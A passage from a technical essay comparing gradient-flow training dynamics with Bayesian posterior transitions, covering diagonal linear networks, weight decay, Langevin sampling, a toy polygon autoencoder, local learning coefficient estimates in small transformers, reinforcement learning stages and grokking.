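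To follow the path, let each uᵢ start at √2·α and each vᵢ at zero, and measure time in units of ln(1/α). For each coefficient, define zᵢ as minus the integral over time of ∂L/∂βᵢ. This number records the size of the coefficient on a logarithmic scale, because |βᵢ| is of order α^(2(1−|zᵢ|)) once it has begun to grow. In the limit, three rules determine the path:

- zᵢ changes continuously and stays between −1 and 1.
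- βᵢ is zero while zᵢ is strictly between −1 and 1.
- βᵢ can be positive only when zᵢ = 1, and negative only when zᵢ = −1.

At the origin the gradient is (−0.1, −0.08), so z₁ reaches 1 at time 10, when z₂ is 0.8. The first coefficient then becomes active and the path jumps to (0.2, 0). There the gradient is (0, −0.06), so z₂ reaches 1 after another 3.3 units of time.

Both coefficients could now be nonzero, but the path cannot jump to the optimum because the first coefficient there is negative, which requires z₁ = −1, and z₁ is still 1. The path goes instead to (0, 1.6), the best fit without negative coefficients, so the first feature drops out.

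At (0, 1.6) the gradient is (0.06, 0), so z₁ falls. It has to go from 1 to −1, which takes 33.3 units of time, about 70% of the run. Then the first feature returns with the opposite sign, and the path reaches the optimum.

| Coefficients | Loss | Time of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.07 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.06 | 10 |
| (0, 1.6) | 0.006 | 13.3 |
| (−0.2, 2) | 0 | 46.7 |

Pesme and Flammarion prove that the loss falls at every jump, but here the number of active features goes 0, 1, 1, 2. They also show that more complicated data can make several features switch on or off at once. If the features are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients are few and well separated, the network learns the coefficients one at a time, from largest to smallest, and keeps them all.

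This path differs from the greedy one, which takes the fastest escape direction from each saddle. Pesme and Flammarion note that the greedy procedure would match orthogonal matching pursuit, which can end at a different solution. In their algorithm, the next saddle depends, through the numbers zᵢ, on the whole earlier path, whereas a posterior does not depend on any path.

### Does any sample size favour the first saddle?

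To compare this path with a Bayesian learner, we let the number of observations n grow while the average products of the inputs stay the same, and add unit-variance output noise. We consider two models, each with only one of the features. Both have λ = 1/2 and m = 1, but the loss per observation is 0.054 lower for the model with the second feature. The sum of the leading terms of the free energy is therefore lower at the second saddle at every sample size.

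With standard Gaussian priors on the weights, the integrals favour the second feature at every sample size, by about 2 to 1 after 20 observations and about 75 to 1 after 100. Constants could in principle have changed this for small n, since the coefficient 0.2 is closer to the peak of the prior than 1.6 is.

In the full network, the second feature lowers the loss by 0.064 on its own, and adding the first lowers it by another 0.006. With a broad prior, these gains become detectable at around 8 and 83 observations. The Bayesian learner therefore uses the second feature alone and then both features, but never only the first. λ does not affect this order because it is the same for every true vector in a diagonal network.

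### A prior as narrow as the initial weights

These comparisons give gradient flow tiny initial weights but give the Bayesian learner a broad prior. Suppose instead that every weight has a Gaussian prior with a small variance α². For one slope β with input variance v and covariance c = βv, minus the log posterior is, up to a constant,

½nv(ab − β)² + (a² + b²)/(2α²).

The earlier calculation for a standard Gaussian prior still applies, except that the peak of the posterior now leaves the origin when nc exceeds 1/α². The negative curvature c of the loss at the saddle therefore determines both how fast gradient flow escapes and how much data the posterior needs to move away. In the two-slope example with unit noise, the threshold is 0.5/α² observations for the slope of 0.5 and 0.67/α² for the other slope, which is the same order as in gradient flow.

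For a given product ab, the smallest possible value of ½(a² + b²) is |ab|. If α goes to zero while nα² stays fixed, the posterior of a diagonal network therefore concentrates on the coefficients that minimize

L(β) + (|β₁| + |β₂| + …)/(nα²).

Statisticians know this problem as the Lasso. For Pesme and Flammarion's data, its solution changes as follows:

| nα² | Active features |
|---|---|
| below 10 | none |
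| 10 to 13.3 | first |
| 13.3 to 16.7 | first and second |
| 16.7 to 50 | second |
| above 50 | both, the first with a negative sign |

With a narrow prior, some sample sizes favour the first feature. When the prior standard deviation is 0.01, these range from about 100,000 to 133,000 observations. The Bayesian learner also drops the first feature and later includes it again with the opposite sign.

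Pesme and Flammarion explain why the two paths are so similar. The Lasso condition has the same form as the gradient flow equation, with 1/t as the penalty strength, but it uses the gradient at the current solution instead of the average gradient over the whole trajectory. The Lasso solution also changes continuously, whereas gradient flow jumps.

The agreement comes from the product of weights, which creates the saddle at the origin and makes the penalty on a coefficient proportional to its size. It does not come from λ, because the term λ log n is negligible compared with penalties of order 1/α². If α is fixed and n keeps growing, the prior eventually stops mattering and the usual free energy formula applies.

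Matching the prior to the initial weights does not guarantee agreement either. Suppose that, for the whitened modes of strength 1 and 0.9, the weaker mode's weights have twice the variance of the stronger mode's, both in the prior and at the start of training. The Bayesian threshold is inversely proportional to the variance, so Bayesian learning picks up the weaker mode first. The switching time in gradient flow depends on the variance only through its logarithm. If w(0) is 10⁻⁶ for the stronger mode and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the weaker, they switch at times 6.9 and 7.2, so gradient flow learns the stronger mode first.

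### Minibatch noise with weight decay

In simulations by Corlouer and colleagues, minibatch noise slowed the modes but kept their order. The outcome can be quite different with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero by adding a penalty ρ‖θ‖² to the loss. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2024) prove that stochastic gradient descent can jump from higher to lower rank but not back when linear networks with at least three layers are trained to fill in the missing entries of a matrix.

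A single mode shows why there is no return. If all L weights of the mode equal a, gradient flow with weight decay gives

da/dt = a^(L−1)(s − a^L) − 2ρa.

With three layers, the data term increases a at a rate of about sa² when a is small, and weight decay reduces it at a rate of 2ρa. For s = 1 and ρ = 0.01, weight decay is the larger term whenever a is below about 0.02, and the mode shrinks to zero. With two layers, both terms are proportional to a, so a small mode grows back if s is greater than 2ρ. In deeper networks, weight decay turns the saddle at the origin into a local minimum, and there can be other local minima of different ranks.

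Sampling noise can push a mode below the threshold. Wang and Jacot draw one known matrix entry at random for each step. By chance, every draw for many steps in a row may come from the same r columns. The output weights for the other columns then only decay, and the network ends up with rank close to r.

For each r ≥ 1, they define a set of weights that are bounded, nearly balanced and approximately of rank r or less. If the learning rate and the definition's tolerances are small enough, training enters this set with probability 1 and never leaves it.

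Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the average wait for a jump can be "absurdly large". For a 2 × 2 matrix and r = 1, the lower bound on the probability of a jump within T steps is (1/2)^T, which is about 10⁻¹⁵ for T = 50. Their proof also assumes sampling with replacement. If training goes through the shuffled data once per epoch, the sequence of draws it relies on may never occur.

They did observe jumps with large learning rates and strong decay. In one experiment, they trained a three-layer network of width 100 on three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, 1, 0.25 and 1. The missing entry had to be 4 for the matrix to have rank one. The network jumped from rank two to rank one after about 2,000 steps. They started side runs from various points in this run, with weaker decay and a smaller learning rate. The side runs started after the jump recovered the missing entry, but those started before it did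 not. On a harder version of the task, none of five three-layer networks jumped, but all five four-layer networks did.

### Langevin sampling can return

Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise of equal strength to every weight, whatever the weights' current values. Its long-run density is proportional to exp(−loss/temperature). This density is a Bayesian posterior if the temperature is 1/n, with weight decay acting as a Gaussian prior.

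Wang and Jacot point out that Langevin dynamics always has some chance of moving between any two local minima, in either direction, and spends more time at those with lower loss. Minibatch noise, by contrast, is very weak in the directions that raise the rank. Under their conditions, any long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent covers only weights of rank approximately one or less, even if fitting the data requires a higher rank. Longer training can therefore lower the rank, whereas a Bayesian learner tends to move to higher ranks as the number of observations grows.

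Langevin dynamics can also become trapped in the limit of vanishing noise. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies how it moves among weights that all fit the data perfectly. For the loss (ab)², these weights form two crossing axes. At a point on the a-axis, b can fluctuate over a range proportional to 1/|a|, which is wider near the crossing. When these fast fluctuations are averaged out, a drifts towards zero at a rate of about 1/|a|. In the limit, the process reaches the crossing, where the multiplicity is highest, and stays there.

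More generally, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion that passes to strata with smaller λ, or with equal λ and larger m, and cannot go back. He does not prove that Langevin dynamics converges to it. With any fixed amount of noise the process can still return, but in this limit λ and m influence a form of training. They affect only movement among weights with the same loss, whereas the one-way jumps of stochastic gradient descent can also lead to a worse fit.

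| What changes | Dynamical order | Bayesian order | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: whitened inputs, small equal weights | larger s first | larger s first | agree |
| Unequal input variances, broad prior | larger covariance first | larger explained variance first | can differ |
| Weaker mode starts much larger | weaker mode first | stronger mode first | differ |
| Large initial weights | no order by s | larger s first | differ |
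| Two correlated features, broad prior | first, second, both | second, both | differ |
| Two correlated features, narrow prior | first, second, both | first, both, second, both | nearly agree |
| Minibatch noise and weight decay, three or more layers | higher rank to lower, no return | lower rank to higher as n grows | opposite directions |

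## What measurements in nonlinear networks show

We can work out both learning orders by hand in a linear network, but in nonlinear networks researchers have to measure them, usually by plotting the loss during training next to an estimate of the local learning coefficient. This comparison goes back to Chen and colleagues, who tracked both the posterior and training in a small autoencoder. Most later experiments track only training.

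### Six features in two dimensions

The network has six inputs, two hidden dimensions and six outputs. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b is a vector of six biases. The loss is the average squared error in reproducing x. Each example has exactly one nonzero input, which is equally likely to be any of the six and has a value between 0 and 1.

Each column of W is a vector in the plane that encodes one input feature. Vectors at wide angles interfere little because the ReLU removes negative overlaps. At the critical points relevant here, the tips of the vectors form regular polygons.

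A pentagon encodes five features and outputs zero for the sixth. If the network instead always outputs the sixth feature's average value, 1/12, the loss falls by (1/12)², or about 0.007. This solution is a critical point called the 5⁺-gon.

| Critical point | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

At these three points, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The network has 18 parameters. Rotating the whole hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions remain and λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its negative bias can also vary without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives λ = 7. When that bias is 1/12 instead, this extra freedom disappears.

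Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets for each sample size and ran six Markov chains on each dataset to sample the posterior. They sorted the samples by the number of corners and positive biases. The sorted samples showed the move from pentagon to hexagon described earlier, at 600 to 700 observations. A version with five features showed a similar move from square to pentagon.

The method works only for a limited range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 observations, many samples were too far from any known polygon to classify reliably. At 4,000, most chains started near a 5⁺-gon and rarely left, so the proportions depended on where the chains began.

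### The transitions seen in training

Chen and colleagues then trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. One set of runs started near a square, so that training would pass through critical points with high loss. About a quarter of 30 random seeds produced a transition. Another 400 runs started from samples from the posterior given 100 observations, which is where a Bayesian learner with little data would be. Some of the agreement about which polygons appear therefore comes from the choice of starting points.

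The plateaus matched the known critical points, most of them variants of the square. In the notation below, each plus sign marks an unencoded feature with constant output 1/12, and each minus sign marks a corner whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero. The square 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ encodes only one feature because three of its four corners always output zero.

The last column gives the sample size at which the two free energies cross. We calculated it from the paper's losses, λ values and prior terms.

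| Transition in training | Features encoded | Increase in λ | Crossing at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 1 → 2 | 0.2 | 23 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 2 → 3 | 0.9 | 94 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1 → 2 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 2 → 3 | 0.8 | 82 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 3 → 4 | 1.9 | 220 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 3 → 4 | 1.7 | 190 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 4 → 5 | 1.2 to 2 | 240 to 380 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 5 → 5 | 1.5 | 1,590 |

The range for 4⁺ → 5 comes from two values for the increase. The paper uses 2 in one calculation, which puts the crossing at 380. Subtracting its estimate of 5.8 for 4⁺ from the exact value of 7 for the pentagon gives 1.2, which puts the crossing at 240.

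In every row but the last, each transition adds one encoded feature, much as each transition in a linear network adds one mode. In runs with several transitions, the crossings occur in the same order as the transitions.

This agreement is a weak test of the order, because all the features are equally common, with no strong or weak ones that could come earlier in one account than in the other. The order reflects only the number of features, and moving from one of these squares back to the previous one would raise the loss by about 0.05.

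### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

In their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, Chen and colleagues propose that when neural network training moves between two regions, the posterior also moves between them as the sample grows. Training lowers the loss, so the main obstacle to this posterior transition would be λ also falling, because the two free energies might then never cross.

As noted earlier, they trace the shared polygons to the shared loss. They see no necessary relation between the transitions themselves.

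Their analysis supports antecedents for six of the eight transitions. It is inconclusive for 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻. In both cases the estimated increase in λ is much smaller than the standard deviations of the estimates, which are about 0.8 to 1. The crossings would also occur at sample sizes too small for the free energy formula to be reliable.

The hypothesis is weaker than it may sound because its definition of a Bayesian transition only requires two regions to swap places in the ranking by posterior probability, even if a third region holds nearly all the probability. In the transition 5 → 5⁺, for example, the 5⁺-gon overtakes the pentagon at about 1,590 observations, when the hexagon is already far more probable than either. According to the formula, the 5⁺-gon is not the most probable region at any sample size.

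Training and the posterior therefore leave the pentagon in different directions. The posterior moves to the hexagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw training do so. This may be because the gradient for the sixth feature is exactly zero when its output is zero on every input and its arrow is short enough. The 5⁺-gon is a local minimum apart from rotations, so gradient flow that reaches it stops there. In a wide linear network, by contrast, a path of decreasing loss leads from every saddle to a perfect fit.

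### How reliable are the estimates for squares?

The λ values for the squares are much less certain than those for the pentagon and hexagon. The loss is not twice differentiable at a square, so the free energy formula, which assumes an analytic loss, does not strictly apply. In a version with four features, the calculated λ for the same square is 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on which side one approaches it from.

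Chen and colleagues estimated the missing values with the sampling method of Lau and colleagues. They used smaller steps at high-loss points, where the samples can escape to lower loss, and discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had lower loss than the critical point. The estimates were 7.7 for the pentagon, 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon and 9.0 for the hexagon, reasonably close to the exact values.

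But the step size was up to 100 times smaller for the squares than for these three polygons, while the number of steps was always 10,000. With smaller steps, the sampler explores less of the surrounding region, which can itself lower the estimate. So part of the rise in estimated complexity from squares to hexagons may come from the sampler settings.

### Transformers

Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and their co-authors applied the estimator to two small transformers in a 2025 journal paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context, meaning that each input contained examples from a new random linear function and the model had to predict the next output.

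Researchers estimated the local learning coefficient throughout training and divided each run into stages at the plateaus of the resulting curve. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage. A language model first learned which token tends to follow which, and then learned common longer sequences. In its third and fourth stages it built an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

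The published numbers can also be used to check what made the estimates rise. Each estimate is the average loss of the sampled weights minus the checkpoint's loss, multiplied by a constant t, which was 21.7 for the language model and 66.7 for the regression model. The change in the samples' average loss is therefore the change in the estimate divided by t, plus the change in the checkpoint's loss. The last column shows this result, using the test loss to approximate the loss on the sampling data.

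| Stage | Main development | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ | Implied change in samples' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | pairs of tokens | −2.33 | +26.4 | −1.11 |
| Language 2 | common sequences | −1.22 | +22.5 | −0.18 |
| Language 3 | start of induction circuit | −0.18 | −1.57 | −0.25 |
| Language 4 | induction heads | −0.40 | +8.62 | 0.00 |
| Language 5 | none identified | −0.34 | +1.77 | −0.26 |
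| Regression 1 | best guess without examples | −0.32 | +21.4 | 0.00 |
| Regression 2 | learning from examples | −2.21 | +149 | +0.02 |
| Regression 3 | less robust to large inputs | −0.07 | −12.3 | −0.25 |
| Regression 4 | many normalization weights near zero | −0.05 | −44.1 | −0.71 |
| Regression 5 | none identified | −0.029 | +3.56 | +0.02 |

During the first two regression stages, the model's loss fell by 2.53 in total, while the average loss of the samples hardly changed. The complexity estimate rose by about 170, and t times the fall in loss is 169, so the complexity curve in these stages is almost an upside-down copy of the loss curve. The rise still reflects the fact that perturbing the weights raises the loss more in a better network, but it is not evidence independent of the loss.

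The estimate fell in the third and fourth regression stages. The loss barely changed in these stages, but the perturbed networks performed much better than before. At the same time, many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other parameters. The paper suggests that this explains part of the fall in the estimate.

Loss fell in all ten stages, and estimated complexity also fell in three of them, so falling loss does not always come with rising complexity, even in these two models. Repeating the training with five seeds gave similar stages. According to the paper, saddle-to-saddle theory does not explain the falling complexity, and neither does the usual Bayesian transition. A lower λ at constant loss would reduce the free energy, but there is no full theory of these stages.

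The estimates also come from checkpoints that are generally not minima, where the local learning coefficient is undefined. Strong localisation kept the estimates stable, but the paper leaves open what they measure there. One suggestion is that they describe a different loss function that has a critical point at the current weights. The estimates do reflect more than the largest curvatures of the loss, since the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues did not show three of the four stage boundaries in the regression model.

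### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) derived a free energy formula for this setting. Their generalized posterior gives more weight to policies with low regret, which is the gap between the best possible expected reward and the agent's expected reward. The formula predicts that a Bayesian learner moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

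They tested whether ordinary training does the same, using a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the other 60%. The policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers. The environment is small enough to calculate the regret exactly.

Training usually paused at two policies before reaching the best one. Under the first, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability wherever it is. Under the second, it heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if that is on the way. Under the best policy, it goes straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average estimates of the local learning coefficient for these policies were 28 (standard deviation 6), 126 (47) and 329 (85).

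These differences are large, but Elliott and colleagues chose the settings to maximize the share of runs with two transitions. When they made the agent value delayed rewards more and put the cheese in random places at least as often as before, training skipped the middle policy. In every run, the estimate fell gradually late in the final stage, although the policy hardly changed.

The link to the Bayesian theory remains an analogy. The theorem's conditions are guaranteed only at policies with the lowest regret, so they must be verified separately at the two intermediate plateaus. Elliott and colleagues also leave open how the generalized posterior relates to gradient descent. Their staircases show the order in which training finds policies, but not whether the posterior would concentrate on them in the same order as the number of observations grows.

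### From matching curves to predicting transitions

Loss can fall and complexity can rise under many learning orders. In the earlier example with two slopes, gradient flow and the Bayesian learner fit different slopes first, yet for both the loss falls and the number of fitted slopes rises. Distinguishing the orders requires identifying each feature and comparing when it appears in training with the sample size at which the posterior begins to include it.

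Predicting a transition in advance would also be a stronger test. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the evidence from local learning coefficients is largely retrospective. Researchers have matched changes in the curves to known events after training, but have not yet predicted one beforehand.

Lakkapragada tested whether differences in free energy are related to how long a transition takes. One experiment concerned grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later begins to generalize. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) also study grokking with the local learning coefficient, treating it as a sign of competing solutions with different statistical properties.

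By analogy with the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions, Lakkapragada hypothesized that the time between memorizing and generalizing is proportional to exp(β·ΔF), where ΔF is the difference in free energy and β is an effective inverse temperature. He trained 500 networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of all pairs as training data, and 168 grokked. The logarithm of the transition time decreased as ΔF increased, but the fit explained little of the variation.

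Lakkapragada counts this negative slope as consistent with the hypothesis, but the formula as written predicts a positive slope when β is positive. It is therefore unclear which result would have counted against the hypothesis.

He repeated the test on 60 toy models of superposition, the family that includes the polygon network. The slope was positive when he smoothed the loss curve before looking for transitions, and negative when he used a simpler method without smoothing. He called this experiment inconclusive.

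Theory also gives a reason to expect mixed results, because the waiting time in the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between their energies. Lakkapragada proposes estimating these barriers as a next step. Those estimates would not apply to linear networks, where gradient flow leaves each saddle without crossing a barrier. The length of each pause there depends on the initial weights, which do not appear in the free energy.
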